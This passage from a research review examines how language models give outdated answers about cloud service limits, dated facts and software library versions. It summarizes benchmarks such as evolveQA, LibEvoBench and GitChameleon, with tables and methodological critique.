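Another question in the test is how many days of past data a program can request from Amazon Connect, a service for running call centers. The correct answer is 90 days, and a yes-or-no version offers 14 days as a false alternative. Suppose AWS had set the limit at 14 days in 2022 and raised it to 90 in March 2024 (these dates are invented). GPT-5-mini, with a cutoff of May 2024, should answer 90. Llama 3.1 8B has a cutoff of December 2023, before the increase, so the question would not be in its test. Even if AWS raised the limit again in 2025, 90 would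 still count as correct for GPT-5-mini.

The number of questions therefore ranged from 717 for the model with the earliest cutoff to 922 for those with the latest. In the largest set, 550 questions were about AWS, 203 about Azure and 169 about disease outbreaks. Each question came in an open version, a multiple-choice version and a pair of yes-or-no questions. The wrong multiple-choice options were older answers where possible.

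The team also wrote over 1,000 control questions about unchanged facts from the same sources. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the open answers as current, outdated or incorrect (matching neither the current fact nor an earlier one).

### Outdated answers outnumbered current ones

Nakshatri and colleagues tested 12 models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google, with cutoffs between August 2023 and August 2024. The table shows the percentage scores of seven of them on the open AWS questions.

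| Model | Current | Outdated | Incorrect | Correct on unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 29.6 | 42.9 | 27.4 | 55.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | 27.0 | 50.2 | 22.8 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 54.7 | 22.5 | 41.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6 | 54.9 | 22.5 | 42.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.2 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.2 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 18.8 |

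On both AWS and Azure, all 12 models gave outdated answers more often than current ones. Across the three sources, 23 to 55 percent of answers were outdated. Accuracy was lower for changed facts than for unchanged ones, by 6 to 26 percentage points on AWS and 8 to 31 points on disease outbreaks. On Azure the gap reached 27 points, but the two smallest models showed almost none because they did badly on both kinds of question.

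The size of these gaps is hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini gave an answer that was true at some point, whether current or outdated, for about 73 percent of the changed AWS facts, compared with 55 percent of the unchanged ones. Every other model in the table also scored well above its result on unchanged facts. One reason is that a changed fact has several answers that were true at some time, so a model is more likely to give one of them. Another may be that AWS announces changes to the same attribute repeatedly, while an unchanged fact may have appeared in only one post. The questions about unchanged facts also came from documents outside the four most changeable groups of topics, which probably made those facts more obscure.

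If so, the control questions were harder than they should have been, and the comparison understates how much change hurts accuracy. But the two sets of questions may differ in other ways too, and the team couldn't confirm that every control fact had stayed the same.

The word "outdated" also covers two situations. Some changes are *superseding*, meaning the new fact replaces the old one. The number of AWS regions offering Kendra, a service for searching company documents, went from 4 to 5 to 7, and only the last number is still right. Other changes are *additive*, as when Kendra gained new ways to find out which documents a user may see while the earlier ways remained valid. A model that names only an early method gives a true but incomplete answer, which the grader could easily have counted as outdated.

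Most models were less accurate on superseding changes, where a new fact replaces an old one, than on all changes together. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on open AWS questions fell from 29.6 to 20.5 percent, and its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 60 to 47 percent. So incomplete answers can't fully explain the high rate of outdated ones.

### Did the models know the newer fact?

When a model had given an outdated answer to an open question, Nakshatri and colleagues checked its answer to the multiple-choice version. On average, the models picked the current answer in 45.2 percent of these cases for AWS, 41.3 percent for Azure and 32.4 percent for disease outbreaks. The team concludes that the models had the newer fact in their weights but failed to recall it without a cue. This would be the same kind of failure as the parametric temporal conflict that Hossain and colleagues found in base models.

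Some of these correct choices could be guesses. If a model knows the current answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random from *n* options on the rest, it will get a share *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n* right. A score of 45.2 percent then implies that *k* is about 27 percent with four options and about 18 percent with three. For disease outbreaks, *k* would be about 10 percent with four options, and with three the score would be no better than chance.

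Random guessing is only a rough assumption, which could be wrong in either direction. A model that has learned the old answer well should choose it when it is on the list, so a correct choice would be stronger evidence than the calculation suggests. But limits on cloud services tend to rise, so a model that has never seen the latest change could do well by picking the biggest number. A simple check would be to ask similar multiple-choice questions about changes after the cutoff, which can't be in the model's training data. The team didn't report such a test.

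The yes-or-no questions also provide only weak evidence. On AWS, the models answered both questions in a pair correctly 36 to 43 percent of the time, while random guessing would give 25 percent. Some models also tend to answer yes. On the control questions, Gemma 3 4B said yes to about 81 percent of the true statements and 63 percent of the false ones.

It also isn't certain that each new fact was in the training data. The team estimated whether a model had been trained on a document by measuring how much probability it gave to the document's least likely words. For Llama 3.1 8B, this method flagged 77 percent of AWS posts from before the cutoff as training data, but also 50 percent of posts from after it, which the model could not have been trained on. This is decent evidence that the earlier posts were in the training data on average, but it doesn't show whether any particular post was.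 The training data may also include much less text from the last few months before the cutoff than from earlier years, as the work on effective cutoffs showed.

Grading errors matter less for the overall pattern. Four team members checked a sample of 100 questions and found that the grader was right about 96 percent of the time. They judged about 92 percent of the reference answers correct, although only 80 percent of the questions passed all three of their quality checks. The distinction between "outdated" and "incorrect" answers is less reliable. GPT-4.1-mini regraded the Claude models' answers, apparently on a smaller set of questions, and labeled 22 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on disease outbreaks outdated, while the main grader labeled 38 percent outdated.

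Phan and Nguyen's test on Vietnam's provinces is better evidence that models can have learned a new fact and still give the old one. The models answered in their own words, without a list of options to guess from, and adding only a date often led them to name the new province.

Phan and Nguyen also tested models without knowledge of the reform. When the question mentioned the 2025 reorganization, three of these models began naming the new province in 19 to 43 percent of answers, presumably by guessing which neighbor the old province had merged with. When the question gave only a date, they did so in 1 to 8 percent of answers, so guessing explains little of the improvement from adding a date.

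The test also included places that the reform hadn't changed. Most of the informed models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered these correctly when the question included a date, but Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed some of them in a neighboring province. Their accuracy on unchanged wards, the smallest local units, fell by about 20 percentage points. Including a date can lead a model to answer as if something had changed when it hadn't.

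These results are also much newer than evolveQA's. Nine of the 13 Claude models in the study knew about the reform. Seven of those nine named the new province alone in response to at most 10 percent of plain questions, while Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so for about half. The improvement is large, but the subject is far from software.

There is good evidence that models sometimes give an outdated answer even though they have learned the newer fact. For cloud services, the share of outdated answers with this cause is uncertain. If the evolveQA questions had four options, a reasonable estimate for AWS would be about a quarter of outdated answers.

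### Adding dates and exact names

Nakshatri and colleagues added two kinds of hint to the open questions. One named the product, topic and attribute, and the other gave a "current date". The date usually made little difference. For example, it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on AWS only from 29.6 to 29.8 percent, while the names raised it to 34.0 percent. The largest gain from names alone was 11 points, for the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Azure. For disease outbreaks, the names often didn't help, and they made some models less accurate.

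The result for dates is compatible with the Vietnamese test, where a date helped a great deal, because the two tests used different kinds of date. Phan and Nguyen used a date after the reform. The "current date" in evolveQA was a random date before the model's cutoff, within the period that the question covered. In the invented example about Amazon Connect, a hint of January 2024 would come before the increase to 90 days, so a model that used the date properly would answer 14 days, and the grader would call that outdated. The evolveQA result therefore doesn't show whether today's date would help with questions about software.

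Exact names helped, which suggests that some models had been answering a slightly different question. For example, a storage device can have one limit for its total capacity and another for a particular kind of transfer. People can reduce this problem by using the limit's exact name from the product's settings or documentation.

### Questions about an earlier date

evolveQA always counts the latest fact before the cutoff as the right answer, but a project pinned to an old release needs the older fact.

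*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on facts with a stated date, such as who ran Apple on January 1, 1998. The facts came mostly from Wikidata and covered countries, companies, athletes and other organizations. GPT-4o did best, with 72 percent correct when the question named a single day and 76 percent when it gave the whole period. With the whole period given, the average score was about 80 percent for heads of state, 56 percent for companies, 43 percent for athletes and 26 percent for other organizations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that public sources have fewer dated details about the subjects with low scores. The same may be true of small software companies.

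In the next test, the prompt contained a paragraph about the present, but the question was about the past. This resembles giving a model the newest manual when the user has an older release. GPT-4o answered 57 percent of the questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 61 percent, but GPT-3.5 answered only 1 percent. Qwen2.5 72B copied the present-day answer from the paragraph in 64 percent of cases.

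Removing the date from the paragraph raised the rate at which GPT-4o copied the wrong answer from 15 percent to 40 percent. Pages of software documentation often lack a clear date or version number, so the same error could easily happen with real manuals.

Adding an old paragraph to a question about the present lowered accuracy by an average of 18 percent across five models, compared with 48 percent when a new paragraph accompanied a question about the past. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models are better at spotting old text than text from after the date in the question. It may also be that some models had less accuracy to lose, because their training ended before December 2024 and they already did poorly on questions about that month. HoH studies outdated pages among search results, so it belongs with the experiments on supplied documents.

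EvolveBench also included questions about dates for which no answer exists, such as a day in 2050 or one before a company's founding. GPT-4o correctly replied "Unknown" to at least 98 percent of each kind. Llama 3 8B did so for 62 percent of the questions about past dates but only 2 percent of those about future dates.

In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) present TIDE, a test with 3,050 questions about 644 official customs documents issued in Bangladesh between 1969 and 2025. When the government changes a customs rule, the new document states what it replaces and when it takes effect, and the old rule remains the right answer to questions about earlier dates. Sobhani and colleagues note that software is similar, since a new release may deprecate an interface while older releases keep the earlier behavior.

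Nine models answered the questions from memory, with documents found by a search system, and with the correct source documents in the prompt. GPT-5.2 had the best average both from memory, at 35 percent, and with the correct documents, at 68 percent. Even with those documents, its accuracy depended on how the question specified the version:

| What GPT-5.2 had to work out | From memory | With the correct documents |
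|---|---|---|
| A value from one named document | 42% | 87% |
| The value in force on a stated date | 46% | 75% |
| The value in force some time after a stated date, such as three years later | 11% | 60% |

The documents helped a lot, but choosing the right version remained difficult. The scoring was strict, because many answers also had to include the date a rule took effect, and a wrong date could reduce the score to zero. An importer might have found some of those answers good enough. The scores for answers from memory are also hard to interpret, because developers don't disclose their training data and it may not have included some of the documents.

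In the hardest task, the questions began with a false statement about which rule applied. None of the models answered more than 28 percent of them correctly, even with the correct documents in the prompt. A customer could create a similar problem by starting a question with "since the Basic plan includes recording…" when it doesn't, though nobody has tested whether the result applies to subscription plans.

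Another task was to spot errors in statements about the rules. From memory, GPT-5.2 judged only 59 percent of the statements correctly. It rejected 92 percent of the false ones, but the published scores imply that it also rejected about three quarters of the true ones. It correctly explained what was wrong with a false statement only 21 percent of the time. Asking a model "Are you sure that's still true?" may therefore produce doubt that is based on little knowledge.

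### When the reference answers are out of date

The answers that researchers use for grading can go out of date too. SelfAware, a test from 2023, lists China as the country with the most people, so a model that correctly answers India gets no credit.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular tests released between 2017 and 2023 for outdated answers. They picked out questions whose answers can change and used an automatic system to find the current answers on Wikipedia and the wider web. On July 19, 2025, the share of these questions whose reference answers disagreed with the current ones ranged from 24 percent in Natural Questions to 64 percent in BoolQ.

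On 17 to 24 percent of the questions whose answers can change, depending on the test, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but lost credit because the reference answer was old. The effect on a model's total score would be smaller, because many questions in these tests have answers that never change.

Jiang and colleagues' figures only partly support their suggestion that newer models lose more credit to outdated answer keys. Llama 3.2 3B was among the newest of the eight models, but it lost credit this way on only 9 to 11 percent of questions. A model can only lose credit this way if it knows the current answer, so how much current knowledge it has probably matters more than its release date.

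When people checked 105 of the automatic search's answers, about 90 percent matched the evidence it had found. Some apparent changes will therefore be search errors, which matters more for the 24 percent figure than for the 64 percent one.

A test can be partly out of date by the time it is published. Phan and Nguyen's questions describe Vietnam as of July 1, 2025. By the time they published in November 2026, further changes to the status of some provinces and communes had made four of their 7,995 reference answers outdated. They dealt with this by dating that version of the test and planning later ones.

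*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes a more automatic solution. Each question comes with a short program instead of a fixed answer. When someone runs the test, the program converts a word like "yesterday" into a date, opens the relevant website and extracts the current answer. The same method could work for software prices, though the programs would need repairs whenever a seller redesigned its page.

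evolveQA avoids the problem by asking what was true at each model's cutoff. Its reference answers don't expire, but a perfect score wouldn't mean that the model's answers are right today. GPT-5-mini could answer every question correctly and still give limits from May 2024.

### The gap for products and plans

Most of the recent tests of changing knowledge cover subjects other than software. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines. It found that more than ten leading models had trouble matching medical knowledge to the right date. This result makes a general problem more plausible, but the test doesn't measure how often models get software limits wrong.

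evolveQA does cover software, but nobody outside the team can easily repeat it with newer models, because its data were still unreleased in November 2026, according to Phan and Nguyen. All of its published results come from models whose training ended by August 2024. The scores in the table above shouldn't be used to describe the models that people were using in December 2026.

The test also leaves out some common questions about products. Nakshatri and colleagues removed any question that needed a complete list as its answer, such as which regions offer a certain type of server, because their documents might not include every region. "Which plans include single sign-on?" also needs a complete list. Announcements probably cover new features more often than price rises and removals, so a test built from them may miss changes that customers care about.

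No published question-answering test on changing facts appears to ask which subscription plan includes a feature. AWS and Azure charge largely by usage, so their announcements offer little material for such questions. evolveQA's "incorrect" label covers any answer that was never true of the attribute, so it doesn't distinguish a made-up limit from one that belongs to another product or plan.

Much of the material for testing language models on changing product facts already exists. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* shows how to generate questions automatically from tables that record when each fact was true. The Seville group's models of archived price pages contain similar information. Researchers could use them to ask a language model whether a plan included a feature in 2022 and whether it still did in 2024. They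 could then compare each wrong answer with the data for other plans and years to separate answers about the wrong plan from outdated ones. However, yearly snapshots would miss some short-lived prices.

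## Code-writing tests on library versions

Code is the easiest kind of product fact to check because researchers can install an exact release of a library and run a model's code against it, or look up each function in a table of what that release contains. There is no equally complete record of old prices.

LibEvoBench checks answers against a table, while GitChameleon 2.0 runs the code. A table can cover thousands of functions with little effort, but it marks an answer wrong if the model solves the problem with a different function. Running the code accepts other solutions, but someone has to write a problem and tests for each change, so these benchmarks are much smaller.

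### How LibEvoBench works

Cipollone and colleagues covered ten releases each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy. They counted a function as present in a release only if it appeared in both the official manual's index and the installed package. Conflicts they couldn't resolve affected 3.4 percent of the entries in their tables.

A function counts as *stable* if its name and parameters stayed the same in every release covered, and as *evolving* if it was added or removed or its parameters changed. Each model answers questions about both kinds, so its score on stable functions is a baseline for its score on evolving ones.

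The test has about 124,000 items, divided into three tasks:

- **API calling** (29,667 items): The model sees part of a real program from GitHub with one function call missing and has to fill it in. In one example, the program uses PyTorch 2.2 and prints a message that it is compiling a model. The missing call is `torch.compile`.
- **API identification** (39,665 items): The model sees which part of the library a function belongs to and a description with the name removed. For a SciPy 1.7 function that computes the inverse fast Hankel transform, the answer is `ifht`.
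- **Signature recall** (55,094 items): The model sees a function's full name and a release number, and has to write out the function's parameters from memory.

API calling comes in four versions, which give the model different amounts of help:

| Prompt level | What the model sees | What the team scores |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | the code around the gap | the function name |
| L1 | the code and a description with the name removed | the function name |
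| L2 | the same as L1, plus the release number | the function name |
| L3 | the code, the release number and the function name | the parameters |

A program then sorts the answers into correct, invalid (a real function, but the wrong one), anachronistic (from another release) and unknown (in no release). Parameters have the same categories except "invalid".

### The SEUS formula

The team combines the results into a *Software Evolution Understanding Score* (SEUS). For one library and one task, the score is:

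average of 2*SE*/(*S* + *E*) − 0.5 × *D* − 0.5 × *A*

*S* and *E* are the model's scores on stable and evolving functions in a given release, and the first term is averaged over all releases. *D* is the standard deviation of *E* across releases, so it measures how unevenly the model performs. *A* is the share of anachronistic answers on evolving functions. SEUS is the average of these scores over all library-task pairs.

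Suppose a model scores 0.80 on stable functions and about 0.70 on evolving ones, with a standard deviation of 0.04 and an anachronism rate of 0.06. The first term is 2 × 0.80 × 0.70 / 1.50, or about 0.75. The penalties are 0.02 and 0.03, which leaves a score of about 0.70.

The first term is a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two scores than an ordinary average is. A model that scored 0.95 on stable functions and 0.55 on evolving ones would get 0.70 instead of 0.75, so doing well on stable functions can't fully make up for poor knowledge of changes.

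The penalty weights of 0.5 are a judgment call, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same when the team tried 25 combinations of weights between 0 and 1.

### Results for models up to GPT-5.5

Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows six of them, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Stable | Evolving | Gap | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
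| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

The paper reports a gap of 7 to 10 points for the strongest models in one place and 5 to 10 in another. The team's leaderboard shows a gap of 5.6 to 6.9 points for the top three. The newest model tested, GPT-5.5, came out in April 2026, so these scores don't cover the strongest models of December 2026.

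The gap between scores on stable and evolving functions varies widely by task. When GPT-5.5 filled in PyTorch calls with the help of a description, it scored 90.4 on stable functions and 89.0 on evolving ones. When it recalled SciPy parameters, it scored 99.0 and 80.1. On NumPy calls, several weaker models did slightly better on evolving functions than on stable ones. The overall pattern of lower scores on evolving functions is solid, and it also appeared in a smaller test of three more libraries (Django, Transformers and aiohttp), but it doesn't hold for every task and model.

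The team concludes that models mostly confuse real functions instead of inventing new ones, which is true of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On PyTorch identification, for example, GPT-5.5 named the wrong real function for 8.0 percent of evolving functions and a nonexistent one for 6.7 percent. But fabrication was a major problem in models only slightly older than these leading models. GPT-5.1 named a nonexistent function 34.2 percent of the time and the wrong real one 10.0 percent of the time.

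Anachronistic function names were rare, at about 1 percent or less for nearly every model. Cipollone and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that models can identify which release they are writing for. A model that hasn't learned a new function often uses a common one that exists in most releases, and this substitution is counted as invalid rather than anachronistic.

Anachronisms were more common among parameters. In signature recall, 6.3 percent of the PyTorch parameters that GPT-5.5 listed came from a different release, and 6.5 percent were unknown, meaning they appeared in no recorded signature. Unknown parameters outnumbered anachronistic ones for every model and library, although some of the unknown ones may be valid.

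These results suggest that the gap between stable and evolving functions comes largely from models' weak knowledge of changed or new functions, and only partly from mixing up releases. Hossain and colleagues' study of office holders also suggests this, because in most cases where a model preferred the outdated fact, it didn't meet their test for having clearly learned the newer one.

### Why newer releases are harder

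Scores on stable functions were about the same for old and new releases, but scores on evolving functions fell with newer releases. For PyTorch, the gap between the two grew from 7.5 points at the oldest release to 24.8 at the newest for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Letting the models reason step by step raised their scores but barely slowed this growth. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall than smaller ones, but their scores fell in almost the same way.

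*VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar decline in older models such as GPT-4o. The test covers more than 300 Python libraries, and scores fell steadily from versions released in 2015 to those released in 2023.

Cipollone and colleagues give two reasons why the growing gaps can't be due only to the newest releases coming out near or after the models' training cutoffs. First, the gaps also grow for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are later than every release in the test. Second, among models with cutoffs in the middle of the period, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

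The team attributes the decline to how much code used each release when the models were trained. This explanation fits the work on effective cutoffs and the 900-to-100 example of old and new prices, but the team inferred it without counting the code in the training data. The extra 8.3 points also show that the cutoff itself matters for models that haven't seen the newest releases.

The team also points out that scores on stable functions from the same releases didn't fall, which rules out questions about newer releases being harder in general. This is weak evidence about how the amount of training text affects scores, because a function that hasn't changed since 2019 appears in years of examples.

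An earlier test, *RustEvo²* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025), compared how models handled changes from before and after their cutoffs. A language model wrote the programming tasks, based on 588 changes to Rust and its add-on libraries. Rust is a programming language with a new release about every six weeks. Five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, solved 56.1 percent of 204 tasks about changes from July to October 2023, before or around their cutoffs. They solved 32.5 percent of 220 tasks about changes from September 2024 to January 2025, after their cutoffs.

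The two groups contain different tasks, and the later ones may be harder. When the models also received information about the function they needed, they solved 70.9 percent of the earlier tasks and 41.4 percent of the later ones, which widened the gap from 23.6 to 29.5 points. If missing knowledge were the only problem, this information should have narrowed the gap. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of information about functions they already know. Giving the same tasks to models trained after January 2025 would help settle the question. If those models still scored lower on the later tasks, difficulty would explain part of the gap.

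In a related experiment, retrieving documentation for changes after the cutoff raised the average success rate of five models from 34.9 to 48.4 percent. Retrieval reportedly closed about 60 percent of the gap between having no information and having exactly the right information. That figure is unreliable because the scores given for exact information are identical to the models' scores on the whole test, which includes older changes.

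### Running the code

LibEvoBench can't show whether a wrong function name would have worked anyway. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *GitChameleon 2.0* by running each solution with the required release installed. They spent about 350 hours writing 328 Python problems based on documented changes to 26 libraries. Each problem names a release, almost always one from before 2024, and comes with one visible test and a larger set of hidden tests. A solution succeeds if it passes the hidden tests.

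One problem requires a violin plot with a smoothing setting of 1.5 in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the parameter `bw`, which that release had deprecated in favor of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The solution failed because the test forbids `bw`. Deprecated parameters can still work, so code that runs without an error may still fail the tests.

The leading models in the original comparison, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, solved about 48 to 51 percent of the problems. The standard error was nearly 3 points, so the differences between these models mean little. Gemini 3 Flash, added later, solved 55.2 percent.

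The test has no comparable problems about unchanged functions, so there is no way to tell how many failures came from ordinary programming mistakes. The scores therefore don't show that version confusion causes half of all code to fail. Misra and colleagues also didn't have people solve the problems for comparison.

For most models, the release year also made little difference between 2021 and 2023, unlike in LibEvoBench. GitChameleon may be too small to show a gradual decline, since its 328 problems are spread over many libraries and years. Most of its releases came out well before the models' cutoffs, so people had time to write about them.

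#### Which changes are hardest

Models struggled with different kinds of change in the two tests that run code. In GitChameleon, they did worst on newly added features, with success rates of roughly 25 to 50 percent, and best on functions that kept their name but behaved differently, at about 55 to 65 percent. In RustEvo², ten models solved 65.8 percent of tasks about newly approved functions but only 38.0 percent of those about changed behavior.

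Differences in the help models received probably explain much of this. In this comparison, Liang and colleagues gave the models information about the relevant function, and a description of a new function tells a programmer most of what they need. The GitChameleon models had to know whether a feature existed yet. Older releases of PyTorch lack the `torch.special` module, for example, so a solution for one of them needs another library. Changed behavior may be harder in Rust because, even with a description in the prompt, the old call still looks right.

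#### Learning from errors

Misra and colleagues also let models retry failed solutions after seeing the error from the visible test. Error messages can apparently make up for a lot of missing knowledge. GPT-4.1's success rate on the hidden tests rose from 48.5 to 63.4 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 48.8 to 65.9 percent. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, went from 33.8 to 67.7 percent, overtaking GPT-4.1.

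The gain may be smaller in ordinary projects. The seaborn test's error message names the two parameters the model should have used, and few programmers write tests this helpful. Success rates also rose more on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, so some corrections fixed only what the visible tests checked.

Documentation also helped, but less. For each problem, a search system picked three documents from a collection of 536, and GPT-4.1's success rate rose to 58.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result with documents, at 59.4 percent. The search found only about half of the relevant documents, so better retrieval might have helped more.

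### Old functions in old code

The code around a gap strongly affects whether a model fills it with an old or a new function. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. For example, PyTorch replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, and `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021.

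The team found 28,125 real functions on the web that used either member of a pair. They cut each function off just before the line that used it and had seven models write the next line. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and six small code models.

Only 9 to 23 percent of completions used either the deprecated function or its replacement, and 25 to 38 percent of those used the deprecated one. Completions that used neither function may or may not have worked.

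The overall rate also depends on the mix of examples. The models chose the deprecated function in 70 to 90 percent of relevant completions when the original programmer had used it, but in only 9 to 18 percent when the programmer had used the replacement. About a third of the examples came from outdated code. With an even split, GPT-3.5's overall rate would have been about 49 percent instead of 37.

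Copying the style of old code isn't always a mistake. A project pinned to PyTorch 1.8 needs `torch.lstsq`, because PyTorch deprecated it only in 1.9. Wang and colleagues didn't check which release each project used, so their study measures how often models use deprecated functions, not how often they use wrong ones. The 9 to 18 percent is better evidence of a problem, because the surrounding code in those cases was already up to date.

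The models had the most trouble with functions that had moved within the library but otherwise worked the same way. Many of PyTorch's changes were of this kind, and about 50 to 70 percent of relevant PyTorch completions used the deprecated function, compared with less than 20 percent for NumPy. Old and new functions seem harder for models to tell apart when their names and uses are similar, which slightly supports the conjecture that models also confuse plans with similar names.

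Wang and colleagues also tried a simple fix. When a model wrote a deprecated function, a program swapped in the replacement and had the model rewrite the rest of the line. This fixed more than 85 percent of cases for the open models. It requires an up-to-date list of replacements, and in a project pinned to an older library version, it could replace a working function with one that version doesn't have.

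### Does it help to name the version?

Three teams compared prompts with and without the library's release number, and none found much difference in the quality of the code.

*LibEvolutionEval* (Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested models on completing code that used PyTorch or the plotting library Matplotlib. Some prompts included a comment with the release number. *VersiCode* (Wu and colleagues) makes a similar comparison. *LibEvoBench* compares prompt levels L1 and L2, and the figures below are for evolving PyTorch functions, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

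| Team | Models | Change in score from naming the release |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o | −2.2 to +2.1 points |
| Kuhar and colleagues | StarCoder2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini | +0.2 to +1.0 points |
| Cipollone and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.1 to +2.8 points |

The improvement that Kuhar and colleagues call significant is at most one point, which would make little difference to a programmer. In LibEvoBench, the gains were 1.7 to 2.8 points with reasoning and −0.1 to 1.6 without it, so reasoning may slightly help models use the release number. GitChameleon can't be used for this comparison because every problem names the release.

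Other information helped much more. In VersiCode, GPT-4o filled in a missing name correctly 71 percent of the time when it could see the lines that import libraries, and 53 percent when it couldn't. In LibEvoBench, adding a description of the function raised scores by 10 to 20 points. In LibEvolutionEval, documentation for the right release added 1.6 to 13.6 points on top of the release number.

The gains from descriptions and documentation do not prove that documents correct outdated knowledge. The description in LibEvoBench mainly states the programmer's goal, which the model would otherwise have to guess from the code. A real user usually knows that goal already and can put it in the question. In LibEvolutionEval, another model wrote each search query after seeing the correct answer, with instructions not to give it away. A programmer who doesn't know the answer may write a worse query.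 Other experiments focus more directly on remedies, including CodeSync and *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), which covers 270 library updates.

#### Why dates sometimes work better

Dates had much larger effects on questions about office holders and Vietnam's provinces, though not in evolveQA, where the date was a random one.

Part of the contrast comes from how the teams chose their questions. Hossain and colleagues looked only at cases in which a date had already led the model to give the newer name, while the code tests averaged over all kinds of functions. For many of those functions, the release number can't change the answer. For example, `torch.compile` has the same name in PyTorch 2.1 and 2.2.

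LibEvoBench's signature recall task would be a better test, because parameters often differ between releases. But all its prompts include the release number, so there are no results without it for comparison.

Another likely reason is that the surrounding code already shows how old it is. The models in Wang and colleagues' study usually matched the old or new style of the code they were completing, so a comment with the release number may add little. In a question about a province or a chief executive, by contrast, the date may be the only clue to the period.

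Training data may also matter. News articles and web pages often give a date near the fact they report, so a model can learn to associate the two. Programmers usually record the library's release in a separate file such as `requirements.txt`, far from the function call it affects. A model may therefore have seen millions of PyTorch calls without learning which release each one belonged to. This explanation is plausible, but none of these teams tested it.

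A clean test would use only functions for which the right answer differs between two releases, leave out the surrounding code and change only the release number. For the pandas function from earlier, for example, the right answer would be `applymap` for release 2.0 and `map` for 2.1. If changing the number still didn't change the models' answers, the test's design would be unlikely to be the reason.

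Until someone runs such a test, there is little reason to expect that naming the release in a code prompt will help much. It is still worth doing, because it takes a few seconds and anyone reviewing the answer will know which manual to check.

### Agents that can check for themselves

The strongest objection to these results is that modern coding agents don't have to rely on memory. They can list the installed packages, read a function's parameters from the library itself and run the code before handing it over, none of which LibEvoBench's main tests allow.

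Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent has no reason to look anything up when an old call still runs. They tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch items. Each prompt stated the exact release, and the model could reason before answering, but it never used the tool.

The setup behind this result made searching unlikely. The model had instructions to output only the missing code, and it could not run its answer to check for errors. A programmer's agent usually has broader instructions and a working copy of the project.

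GitChameleon gives a better idea of what such tools can do, though mostly with older models. Misra and colleagues built agents that could search the web, and gave some of them a sandbox, a safe environment for running code with the right libraries installed. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and using the DuckDuckGo search engine solved 41.7 percent of the problems without the sandbox and 55.3 percent with it. The sandbox helped in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool.

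Search alone was less useful. GPT-4o solved 49.1 percent of the problems when it wrote an answer directly, but only 24 to 34 percent as an agent with a search tool and no sandbox. The agent software may have caused some of that drop. In one problem, a different assistant, Zencoder, needed a mathematical function that PyTorch 1.10 includes as `torch.special.i0`. It searched the web three times, couldn't confirm that the function existed in that release, and wrote its own version, which failed the test because it was too inaccurate for large numbers.

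Coding assistants with internet access and a terminal also had mixed results. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.8 percent of the problems, the same as the model alone. Cline with GPT-4.1 solved 54.6 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for the model alone. These assistants could have installed the required release and tested their code on it, but evidently that didn't guarantee they would check their work well.

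The objection is therefore strongest for mistakes that cause an error. If an agent calls a function that the installed release doesn't have, running the code exposes the problem, and the self-correction results suggest that even weak models can often fix it. Cipollone and colleagues' reply is most convincing for code that runs but is outdated or behaves differently in the installed release. An agent will catch those mistakes only if it reads the warnings, has a test for the changed behavior or checks the manual without being prompted by an error.

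## Tests on plans, prices and included features

There is much less evidence about subscription plans than about library versions, and most of it comes from companies that sell a fix for these errors. Testing answers about plans requires reading many price pages and rechecking them regularly. The academic and independent tests are more trustworthy, but they mostly cover other products.

### Academic and independent tests

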